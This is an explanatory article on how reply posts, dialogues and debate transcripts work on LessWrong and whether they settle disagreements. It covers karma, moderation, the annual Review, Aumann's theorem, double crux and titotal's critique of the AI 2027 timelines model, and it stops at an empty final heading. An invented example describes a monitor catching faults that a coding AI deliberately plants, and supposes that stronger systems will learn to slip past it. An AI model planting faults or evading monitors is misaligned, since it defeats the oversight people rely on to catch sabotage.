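# Reply posts, dialogues and structured debates on LessWrong: how they are run and whether they settle disagreements

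## LessWrong and the ways it lets people answer each other

LessWrong is a public forum and community blog about human reasoning. It also hosts much of the open argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Most of the arguing happens in comments. When a comment is not enough, people turn to one of three longer formats. A reply post is a standalone post that someone writes to answer or refute another post, a paper or a person. A dialogue is a post that a few invited people write together as an exchange of messages, using a tool the site has offered since October 2023. A debate transcript is the published record of an argument that people held elsewhere, for instance in a chat channel, usually with a moderator. Each of these takes far more work than a comment, and it is not obvious that the extra work corrects errors and changes minds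 rather than producing longer statements of the same positions.

### The site and its neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded LessWrong in March 2009. He had been writing since late 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and his essays there became the new site's founding texts. He set the site up as the property of his research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose view of AI is one side of many of the arguments on LessWrong. By 2015 activity had shrunk to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* page. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. It is a nonprofit run by Oliver Habryka and funded largely by donations. In 2025 LessWrong had about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views.

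The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a narrower venue for alignment researchers. The two sites share user accounts, and every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum has a separate score for each post and shows fewer of the comments. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) had 27 points and six comments on the Alignment Forum, compared with 78 points and 25 comments on LessWrong. Someone who follows an argument only on the Alignment Forum may therefore miss most of the discussion.

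The Effective Altruism Forum is run by a different team from LessWrong's and belongs to a different movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Since 2022, an author on either forum has been able to publish a draft on both at once, and later edits carry over to the copy. Each forum has its own comment section, so readers of one can easily miss an objection posted on the other, although a prompt points them to it.

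### What the votes count

Every post and comment has a karma score, the sum of readers' votes, and the site asks people to vote up whatever they want to see more of. According to a table that jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, keeps with other editors, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, made by pressing the button for longer, is worth between one and sixteen points, depending on the voter's karma. A user with 1,000 karma gives six points and a user with 100,000 gives thirteen. A score of 65 could therefore come from ordinary votes by 65 newcomers or strong votes by five users with 100,000 karma each.

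LessWrong has had a second vote on comments, the agreement vote, since June 2022, according to its *Site Meta* page. Readers use it to mark whether they think a comment is right, and it does not affect karma or the order in which comments appear. When the Effective Altruism Forum copied the feature two months later, one user objected that they could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting others to see it. Several people replied that the objection was a good example of such a comment, because it made a sensible case for a view they did not share.

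Posts have no agreement vote, which makes reply posts harder to judge. A reply post's score reflects how many people were glad to have it, weighted by their standing on the site. To find out whether they thought the refutation worked, one has to read the comments.

Moderators have considerable influence over how many people see a post. They sort posts into frontpage posts, which every visitor sees by default, and personal blogposts, which visitors have to look for. A frontpage post should be of lasting interest and try to explain rather than persuade, and a heated reply to a recent event may meet neither criterion. Moderators also curate about three posts a week. A curated post gets a star and is emailed to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, more than half of whom typically open the message. Moderators sort and curate replies separately, so people who received the original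 by email will not receive the rebuttal that way unless it is curated too.

The only automatic path from a post to the posts that answer it is a list, shown under each post, of later posts and comments that link to it, with their dates and scores. The list under a February 2018 post about moderation tools now includes a reply post that Zack M. Davis published on 30 May 2026, more than eight years later. The list mixes rebuttals with passing mentions, and readers have to open each link to tell them apart.

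### Authors as moderators of their own critics

An author with 50 karma can moderate the comments under their own personal posts, and an author with 2,000 can do so under their frontpage posts too. Authors can delete a comment, or a whole thread without leaving a trace on the page, and they can ban a user from one of their posts or all of them. Habryka (2018) explained in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* that the team wanted its best authors to feel safe posting. Authors have to choose a moderation style before they can moderate anything. Under "Easy Going" they delete only obvious spam and trolling, under "Norm Enforcing" they hold people to stated rules, and under "Reign of Terror" they delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive. Commenters receive the text of their deleted comments by private message. The site also has a public log of deletions and bans, which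 a critic suggested in the comments under the announcement.

The argument in those comments has gone on for years, and much of it is about reply posts. One commenter thought that giving people a ban button demands too much of them, because they must judge a critic when they are most likely to be biased. A defender of the button answered that a ban hardly silences anyone, because the critic can still write a top-level post, which is more likely to improve the record than a nested comment. The first commenter called this "localized silencing", since criticism posted elsewhere is harder to find. The defender is right that the critic can still publish, but readers of the original post then have little besides the list of citing posts to help them find the criticism. A moderator who shared the worry suggested displaying reply posts above the comments. Another user predicted that this would produce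 many very short posts with insulting titles.

Critics also have reasons to stay quiet. One commenter argued this under Habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz and broader thoughts on moderation*, which announced the ban of a prolific and abrasive critic. When a critical comment is right, the commenter said, readers downvote the post and forget both it and the critic, whereas a mistaken comment remains as an embarrassment under a post that stays popular. Another commenter disagreed, having found that criticism brings plenty of status, and the site's team pointed out that a "popular comments" section on the front page now gives good critical comments more readers. But the team conceded the general point about comments, and said that it often urges good commenters to generalize their comments and publish them as posts. At that time, the second most upvoted post in the site's history was a reply of this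 kind.

Replies that follow that advice can be long. LessWrong prints an estimated reading time beside each title, and it gives 39 minutes for the blogger titotal's detailed critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. The site's *LW Moderation* page lists Davis's May 2026 reply about the Achmiz ban at 50 minutes.

### The yearly Review

Votes in a post's first week mostly reflect readers' first impressions. To correct for this, LessWrong holds an annual Review, which it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Each winter, users reassess posts from the previous calendar year, which are by then between one and two years old.

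People cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. They then discuss the posts and write reviews for a month, and any post with at least one review enters a two-week final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and the points needed rise faster than the strength of the vote: strength 1 takes 1 point, strength 4 takes 10 and strength 9 takes 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A voter can therefore cast at most eleven votes at strength 9. If a voter uses more than 500 points, all their votes are scaled down in proportion.

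Few posts get through the Review. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) counts 4,826 posts written in 2024. Users nominated 671 of them, and 196 received at least one review and finished with a positive vote total. The site will display 50 as the best of the year, about 1% of the posts written. Only 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, and as in the year before, the organizers weighted the ballots by each user's strong-vote power. The Review therefore gives posts a second evaluation, but by a small and senior part of the readership.

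The review process has an odd flaw as a way of catching errors, which a user pointed out during the latest round. A post with no reviews cannot reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review of a bad post helps it get there. Another user complained that the process looks for good posts and never tries to falsify popular ones. But a critical review that earns ten karma appears wherever the site later spotlights the post. For example, a prominent post on AI control, the project of using AI systems safely even if they turn out to be misaligned, appears with John Wentworth's objection beside it when people skim the best posts of its year. Few other features of the site show criticism to people who were not looking for it.

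### The formats side by side

| Format | Who may speak | Who controls the text | Who sees it | What it costs to write | What obliges the other side to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Any user whom the author or the moderators have not banned | The commenter, but the post's author may be able to delete it | Readers of the post who scroll down, and more if it reaches the front page | Minutes to hours | Nothing, though an unanswered objection stays under the post |
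| Reply post | Any user whose post the moderators accept | The critic, who can also moderate the comments with enough karma | The critic's readers, and whoever follows the link from the original | Hours to weeks | Nothing, except the attention the reply attracts |
| Dialogue | The invited participants | The participants jointly | Anyone who would see an ordinary post | Hours from each participant, plus the trouble of coordinating | Their agreement to take part |
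| Debate transcript | The invited participants and usually a moderator | Whoever edits and publishes the record, normally with the participants' consent | Readers willing to work through a long record | Many hours from several people, plus editing | Their agreement to take part, and a moderator who can repeat the question |

The last column matters most to someone choosing between the formats. Nobody has to answer a comment or a reply post, and silence is hard to interpret because the author may have no answer, be busy, or not have seen it. A dialogue or a moderated debate removes most of that doubt, but only between people who have already agreed to talk, who may be the ones who least needed encouragement to respond. In the discussion of the Achmiz ban, the site's team also said that dialogues had not succeeded "amazingly well", because the results were hard to read and the authors found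 it hard to coordinate.

### Takeoff and the difficulty of alignment

The longest exchanges on the site have mostly been about how hard alignment is and about what people there call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A hard takeoff is sudden, while a soft one is gradual and visible in advance. The two questions are separate, but the answer to one affects the answer to the other. If takeoff is soft, researchers can study failures in weaker systems and fix their methods before the stakes become extreme. If it is hard, the first failure that matters may come before researchers have had any useful practice, and alignment has to work on the first serious try. Someone can expect a soft takeoff and still think alignment is very hard, for instance because methods that work on weak systems might break on strong ones.

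Yudkowsky and MIRI think alignment is very hard, and Yudkowsky expects the dangerous part of takeoff to be fast. His best-known opponent on both points is Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano takes the danger seriously, but he expects a more gradual takeoff and thinks ordinary research has a better chance of coping with it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, shares some of Yudkowsky's worries but has pressed him to justify his confidence. Both debated Yudkowsky at length in the MIRI conversations of late 2021, the largest set of debate transcripts on the site.

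The following year Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and Christiano answered with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". In users' nomination votes for the review of 2022's posts, Yudkowsky's list came first and Christiano's reply fourth (RobertM, 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*). The argument has continued since. LessWrong's listing of top posts for December 2025 includes one by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, on why the case that alignment is hard seems so alien to ordinary human intuition, and an updated model of AI timelines and takeoff appeared on the site on 31 December.

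## Deciding what would settle a disagreement

The argument about AI takeoff has lasted so long partly because it is several arguments at once. People disagree about what will happen, how to reason about machines that nobody has built yet, and particular claims that a reader could check today. Anyone answering a post or judging an exchange should separate these disagreements first, because they are settled in different ways.

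### Kinds of disagreement and ways to end one

A checkable error is a mistake in a proof, a piece of code, a quotation or a statistic that anyone with the right skills can confirm. In a disagreement over a forecast, the two sides predict different outcomes for an event that people will later observe. A disagreement over abstractions is about which general picture to reason from. For instance, one researcher might extrapolate measured trends while another reasons from an argument about what any very capable agent would do. People who disagree over values may expect the same consequences and still want different things.

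An exchange can have five outcomes. In a correction, the author accepts that a specific claim was wrong and publicly changes it. In a concession, a participant says their view has changed but doesn't withdraw any particular published claim. In a narrowing, both sides agree on which smaller question they disagree about. In a registered forecast, they put different probabilities on record for an event whose outcome people will observe. In a restatement, both sides explain their positions better but neither changes its view.

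| Disagreement over | What would settle it | Outcomes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable error | Rerunning the code, reading the source or finding the faulty step | Correction |
| A forecast | The event | Registered forecast now, and perhaps a concession once the result is in |
| Abstractions | Nothing directly, though it helps to find a case where the two pictures predict different things | Narrowing, sometimes a registered forecast, occasionally a concession |
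| Values | No observation | Narrowing, or a concession if someone realizes they had overlooked something they care about |

Any of these disagreements can also end in a restatement, which is a poor result for a dispute about a line of code but may be the best one available for a dispute about values.

Most real disputes mix different kinds of disagreement, as in this invented example. Nadia publishes a post about a monitor, an AI system that reads the code another AI writes and raises an alarm if it finds a deliberately planted fault. By her count the monitor caught the fault in 470 of 500 runs, or 94%. She concludes that companies can rely on monitors like hers for the next generation of coding systems. Tom thinks this is badly wrong and writes a reply post.

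One of the problems Tom found is a bug in Nadia's script. In 200 of the runs, the coding system crashed before it wrote anything, and the script counted every crash as a catch. Without those runs, the monitor caught 270 of 300 faults, or 90%. Nadia can check this in an afternoon, then correct the number and add a note thanking Tom.

Tom also expects next year's coding systems to slip past the monitor. Nadia can't correct this prediction yet, because there are no results. But they can agree to test whether the same monitor will catch at least 85% of the faults planted by the best coding system on sale at the end of next year. Nadia puts the probability at 75% and Tom puts it at 30%, and they register these forecasts. The numbers differ because Nadia and Tom rely on different abstractions. Nadia extrapolates from the catch rates she has measured, while Tom reasons that a system that writes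 better code will also be better at guessing what a monitor checks for.

Now suppose they both knew the monitor would keep catching 90% of the faults. Nadia would still recommend it, because human reviewers would find some of the remaining faults and the coding systems are very useful. Tom would still object, because he thinks no company should run a system that plants faults if one in ten gets through. More test runs wouldn't resolve this. At most, Nadia and Tom can notice that they have different attitudes to risk. That would narrow their disagreement, which is useful because each may have thought until then that the other couldn't understand the test results.

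If Tom puts all of this under the title "Monitoring doesn't work", Nadia has a reason to defend the 94%, because conceding it will look like conceding everything. Readers may also think the bug refutes her conclusion, which hardly depends on whether the figure is 94% or 90%. Tom would do better to say which of his points is about a bug, which is a prediction and which depends on how much risk he would accept.

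### Aumann's theorem

Nadia and Tom might hope that enough honest discussion would close the gap between 75% and 30%. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves a theorem about when it would. The theorem applies to two people who start with the same priors, the probabilities they give to things before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and arrives at a new probability for some event, called a posterior. If the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. The theorem holds even if neither person knows what evidence the other saw.

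The assumptions are demanding. Both people must share a prior, revise their probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require, and report them honestly. Each must also know what the other would have concluded from any evidence the other might have seen.

Two people can settle a disagreement by telling each other only their probabilities. Suppose an urn is equally likely to be two-thirds red and one-third blue or the reverse. Alice draws a ball in private, looks at it and puts it back, and then Bob does the same. Alice's ball is red. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn, so her probability that the urn is mostly red goes from 1/2 to 2/3. Bob's ball is blue, so his probability goes to 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers. Bob knows that Alice would say 2/3 only if she had drawn red, so he now knows that one ball was red and one was blue. Alice can infer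 the same from his number. The chance of those two draws is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 for either kind of urn, so both of them now say 1/2.

They combined their evidence rather than splitting the difference. If Bob had drawn red as well, both would have said 2/3 at the start, and averaging would have left them there. Instead, after hearing each other, both would have moved to 4/5, because two red balls are four times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other one.

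Alice should also expect that, on average, hearing her estimate will bring Bob all the way to it. Before he answers, she thinks there is a 5/9 chance that he drew red and will move to 4/5, and a 4/9 chance that he drew blue and will move to 1/2. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 2/3, which is her own estimate. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies the same fact, which he credits to Robin Hanson, to a more familiar kind of argument. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they met Aumann's conditions, she should expect her reply to move him to about 90% on average, though hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that.

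### How much talk agreement needs

In the urn example, one exchange was enough to reach agreement. When the evidence is more complicated, the two people's revised numbers may still differ, and each has to revise again after hearing the other's. Aaronson proved that this doesn't take too long for honest, rational people to finish, though he had first suspected it might.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They count as agreeing once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by their shared prior. Aaronson showed that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree. For example, they need at most 64 messages to come within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

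The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all the situations the prior allows. Each message people send while they still disagree raises this average by more than δε². The square of an estimate between 0 and 1 is at most 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Aaronson also showed that people don't need to announce exact numbers. If they say only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an outsider who had heard the whole conversation would expect, the number of messages needed still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), though with a larger constant.

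The calculations are much harder than the conversation. Aaronson gives a procedure that would let people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 for the modest targets above. He accepts that the procedure isn't practical.

Agreement is also different from being right, and *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) notes that Aaronson's goal was only agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two tossed coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Both put the probability at 1/2, so they agree immediately and stop, although they would have known the answer if they had told each other what they saw. Exchanging recommendations can be worse than exchanging probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when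 two people tell each other which action they expect to be best, the amount of communication can be arbitrarily large even in problems of low complexity.

### Why researchers still disagree

If the length of the conversation isn't what prevents agreement, Aaronson lists fourteen other possible causes, including vagueness, dishonesty, mistrust and stupidity. He thinks the fundamental one is that people don't have a common prior. For example, he says Sunday school partly gives five-year-olds their priors, so they aren't updating a prior over all possible religions that they share with everyone else.

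Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen argue against treating different priors as a basic fact. They say that whatever made two people's priors differ, such as their teachers or friends, their priors were the same before it happened. Far enough back, only genes are left, and it is hard to be confident in an opinion you would have rejected with different genes. Aaronson replies that working out what you would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. I think he is right about what people do, though that doesn't show whose prior is better.

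People with different priors can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Suppose Bob had started out 80% sure that the urn was mostly blue. After one red ball and one blue ball, he would still be at 80% and Alice would be at 50%. Discussing those draws further wouldn't bring them closer, but drawing more balls would. Alignment researchers who have argued for years have probably told each other most of the evidence they can put into words, so their remaining differences may well be in their priors, or in their abstractions, which is a similar kind of difference.

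The other assumptions fail too. People on LessWrong often give no number, so there is no posterior to become common knowledge. When a researcher does say "10%", readers can't infer the evidence behind it, whereas Bob could infer Alice's red ball. And in a public argument, each side may suspect that the other is trying to win and discount what the other says.

### Double crux

Since numbers reveal so little, it makes sense to compare the reasoning behind them. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed a method for this called double crux. A crux is a belief such that, if you changed your mind about it, you would change your mind about the main question. A double crux is a belief that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, sets out five steps:

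1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. The two people define their terms and choose specific cases. Instead of discussing whether someone should be more outgoing, they discuss whether he should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare lists, or they can work together by saying what it would take to change their minds.
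4. Check the candidate. Each imagines that the question has gone one way and then the other, and looks for any reluctance to change their mind.
5. Repeat, because the first candidate often turns out to rest on something deeper.

The two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the conclusion. In Sabien's example, both sides of a dispute about school uniforms come to agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. This narrows their disagreement to whether uniforms prevent bullying, which they can research.

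The fourth step would show Nadia and Tom, before they spend a year waiting for the result, that their forecast is a crux only for Nadia, although it looks like a double crux. She would withdraw her recommendation if the monitor caught less than 85% of next year's faults. But when Tom imagines it catching 90%, he finds that he would still object, so the result could change only Nadia's mind.

There is little evidence on how well double crux works. When CFAR first described it publicly, in 2016, it said the way people carried it out was still "somewhat in flux". In the handbook, Sabien reports some preliminary success but says the technique has not yet been formally studied. Even if people do better with it, the search for cruxes might not be the reason, because any task that gives two people something to do besides trying to win could help.

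One reader of the handbook described the technique failing when several practitioners discussed a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for something testable when they should have consulted a textbook. The method also needs two people who are willing to show each other where their arguments are weakest. Sabien points out that someone who wants to win has a reason to hide the real crux among eleven supporting points.

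The author of a reply post has to do most of this alone and guess which of the other person's beliefs matter most. The author can check the guess by stating the other person's view in a way that person accepts as their own. People on LessWrong call this passing someone's Ideological Turing Test, or ITT, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of guidelines he posted in 2023, mentions asking someone to try to pass your ITT as a way to find out where you have been unclear. In a dialogue, the other person can say at once whether the summary is right, while a critic writing a reply post can send them a draft to check.

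### Should people aim to converge?

The same list started an argument about whether people who disagree should be trying to agree. Its fifth guideline is to "Aim for convergence on truth" and to behave as if the other person has the same aim. Sabien says that people who disagree are tempted to compromise, when both should be trying to see more of what is true, which will bring them closer together anyway. Most of his explanation is about suspicion of bad faith, which he thinks is much less common than misunderstandings and lapses of temper. He also thinks that people who answer every slight in kind often make things worse, so he suggests giving others an extra chance or two.

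Zack M. Davis (2023), in *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, asked what "convergence" adds to aiming for truth. He compared debates to prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a market puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 85%, so a share that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 15 cents. Kimber, a trader, thinks the chance of rain is 80%, which makes each share worth 20 cents to her, so she buys shares at an expected profit of 5 cents each. Her purchases push the market towards 80%. If she is right, the market has become more accurate because she looked for a place where everyone else was wrong.

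Davis thinks people should likewise enter debates because the discussion so far is mistaken or incomplete, with any agreement being a by-product. He also doesn't see why it matters whether the other person is cooperative, since he can judge their arguments either way and wouldn't deliberately get things wrong to punish them. In the comments, he said he was more worried about groups that congratulate themselves on seeking truth together while using a critic's manner as an excuse to ignore good arguments.

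One commenter objected to the comparison because a trader whose weather model is ten times as accurate as anyone else's should keep it secret, whereas a forum wants her to publish it. Davis called this an important difference that his post hadn't adequately addressed. Another commenter said they couldn't simply judge arguments on their merits, because they found it harder to be fair to someone who seemed hostile. Sabien objected to Davis's claim that disagreeing with someone implies that something is wrong with how they think, since they may just have seen different evidence. Davis answered that he meant disagreement that persists after people have had time to share what they know.

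A reply post, *On aiming for convergence on truth*, largely sides with Sabien. It distinguishes several goals a person might have in an argument, including winning, learning, teaching, persuading the audience and agreeing for its own sake. It interprets Sabien as wanting people to learn and teach, and as expecting convergence to follow. Kimber also expects convergence, because she expects the market to move towards her.

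The same post uses Davis's own picture, in which debaters seek status and esteem, to argue that the other person's motives do matter. If two people argue about theoretical physics in front of an audience that can't follow the calculations, and one does the work carefully while the other offers a plausible story, the audience will probably believe the story. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, an alternative list written in response to Sabien's, addresses the same danger by asking people not to win arguments with "symmetric weapons", methods that work as well for false claims as for true ones.

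The urn example supports Davis on the theory. Alice and Bob ask only what the evidence implies, and when both draw red they abandon a number they already agree on. But Sabien's explanation is compatible with that, so the dispute is largely about whether people argue better in practice when they presume good faith. Both sides answered that question from experience, without data.

Sabien and Davis couldn't narrow their disagreement, because they couldn't agree on what Sabien had said. Sabien told Davis that he couldn't pass the Ideological Turing Test for the post he was criticizing and was attacking a straw man. Davis accepted that he wasn't yet passing it, but said that critics shouldn't have to pass before they reply. He later argued in *Reply to Duncan Sabien on Strawmanning* that if he had misrepresented the guidelines, it should be easy to quote the passage and explain the mistake. A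 commenter who remembered thinking that Davis had misunderstood Sabien disagreed, saying that even if the charge was true, showing it would probably take significant time and effort.

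## Correcting a specific error with a reply post

Quoting a passage and explaining the mistake, as Davis asked Sabien to do, is easiest when the mistake is in a number, a proof or a piece of code. But the critic still has to get the author to fix it and make sure that readers find out. For Tom, who discovered that Nadia's script counted crashes as catches, a good reply post would take six steps:

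1. Quote the exact claim and link to a saved copy of the page. Nadia may edit her post, and readers would then look for the 94% and not find it.
2. Reproduce the result before disputing it. Tom should run the script unchanged and get Nadia's own figure, so that he knows he has the version she used. Then he should change one thing at a time.
3. Say what each error does to the conclusion, starting with the errors that matter most. Tom should admit that the crashes alone hardly affect Nadia's recommendation.
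4. Send Nadia a draft, or explain in the post why not. She may have ignored earlier messages, or a company may be about to rely on the number.
5. Ask for a specific change, such as replacing 94% with 90% in the summary as well as in the results.
6. Ask Nadia to link to the reply from the sentence that was wrong, since few readers will search the list of citing posts for it.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took most of these steps in June 2025. He is a computational physicist, and he wrote the critique in his spare time. It ended up almost as long as the forecast it criticized. The forecast's authors answered it nearly point by point, so it is possible to follow each objection from the critic's post to whatever the authors did about it.

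### The forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with several research supplements, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

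The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes 80% of the time. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months.

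They also had to guess whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model also included an assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

### A curve that reaches infinity

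titotal's longest argument was about the case in which doublings get faster. The authors described this curve in one sentence and gave no equation, so he derived one and checked it against their code. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. After *t* months the horizon is

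15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

As *t* approaches 45, around the start of 2029, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. If a working year has 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but only 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

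The starting horizon makes surprisingly little difference. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. This is because the curve with faster doublings takes 45 months to reach 10 years from 15 nanoseconds, only eight months longer than from 15 minutes, even though the starting point is 60 billion times lower. titotal accepted that a formula can be a good approximation for a while even if it breaks down later, but he wanted strong evidence for such an odd one and didn't think the authors had any.

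AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, replied in full in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It agreed with the mathematics but objected to changing the starting horizon on its own. In its view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be at a much earlier and slower point on the same curve. By that rule, the system's first doubling would take about 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity after about 160 years.

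This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't make the 45 months any more certain. That number is the first doubling time divided by the 10% by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The original model gave the first doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts infinity 25 to 90 months away, but it treated the 10% as exact. At 15%, the curve would reach infinity in 30 months, and at 8%, in 56. Lifland had already added uncertainty about this rate in an update that became public while titotal was finishing his critique.

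### Can a time horizon be infinite?

The authors' main argument for the curve is that a sufficiently advanced AI would be better than people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. If AI can reach that level with finite computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They had mentioned this argument in their original write-up but doubted that horizons would ever become infinite.

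titotal had objected that, taken literally, an infinite horizon means doing a task that would take a person forever. The AI Futures Project answered that people were using two definitions. If the horizon measures how difficult a task is in itself, there will always be something too hard for any AI. If it measures how long people take, as the authors intended, an AI only has to succeed often enough at everything people can do. This narrowed the disagreement, because the two sides had partly been arguing about different quantities.

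Their second argument is about skills. Long tasks depend heavily on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, while very short ones depend more on specialized knowledge. They expect going from 1,000 years to 2,000 to take less progress than going from one minute to two, because planning skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal had asked under his critique what could cause such rapid progress. On the original numbers, the horizon would go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

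The authors' two arguments are strongest for extremely long tasks, but their forecast depends on what happens at horizons between 15 minutes and 10 years. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though he doesn't expect it to. He also estimated how hard successive doublings should be before checking his estimates against the formula. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that these estimates made the formula look too aggressive at short horizons. The authors kept it because they couldn't find a better one that was as simple. That supports titotal's view that this curve was hard to justify, even if some kind of acceleration is likely.

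METR's data can't settle the matter. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend if they were allowed to explain away a few inconvenient data points, and worked out when each would reach the two authors' thresholds:

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research (Jurkovic's settings) | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
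| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually and never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of them. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted on their own blog. They agree that the data allow many futures, but think a forecaster should still choose some curves, weight them and publish the result. Titotal thinks this mostly creates false confidence.

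### The bug

The most consequential error was in the part of the model that handles AI speeding up AI research. That part uses a multiplier that is 1 if AI gives researchers no help and 2 if it doubles their speed. In Lifland's version, the multiplier starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive.

titotal tested this part by running the model backwards. AI tools were weaker in 2022, so the multiplier should have been a little closer to 1. Instead, the overall speed of AI progress fell to about 0.6, as if the tools of 2022 had held researchers back. By this reckoning, progress had become 66% faster since then, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistants were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. titotal concluded that the authors had chosen a bad equation.

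Lifland had intended a different equation and made a mistake in the code. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speedup of 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to average only the part of the speedup above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code therefore overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. The intended equation also never falls below 1, however far back someone runs it.

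Fixing this moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The curve that titotal disliked most also fit METR's past data much better after the fix. The authors called the better fit luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo nearly missed the bug a second time. In his first reply, on the day of the critique, Lifland said they hadn't looked closely at this section and probably wouldn't get to it. The speedup seemed intuitively reasonable to him. He also wrote that the critique didn't significantly change their overall median, but later added a note that it might.

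titotal could have made the problem harder to overlook. He arranged his post in the order of the model's parts, and said so, which left the faulty multiplier among complaints about missing error bars and poorly labelled graphs. He also had evidence that this part mattered. In the authors' more complex method, removing the speedups delayed Lifland's median by four years. A short list at the top, ranked by effect on the date, would have put the failed test in front of Lifland on the first day.

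### The graph and the benchmark

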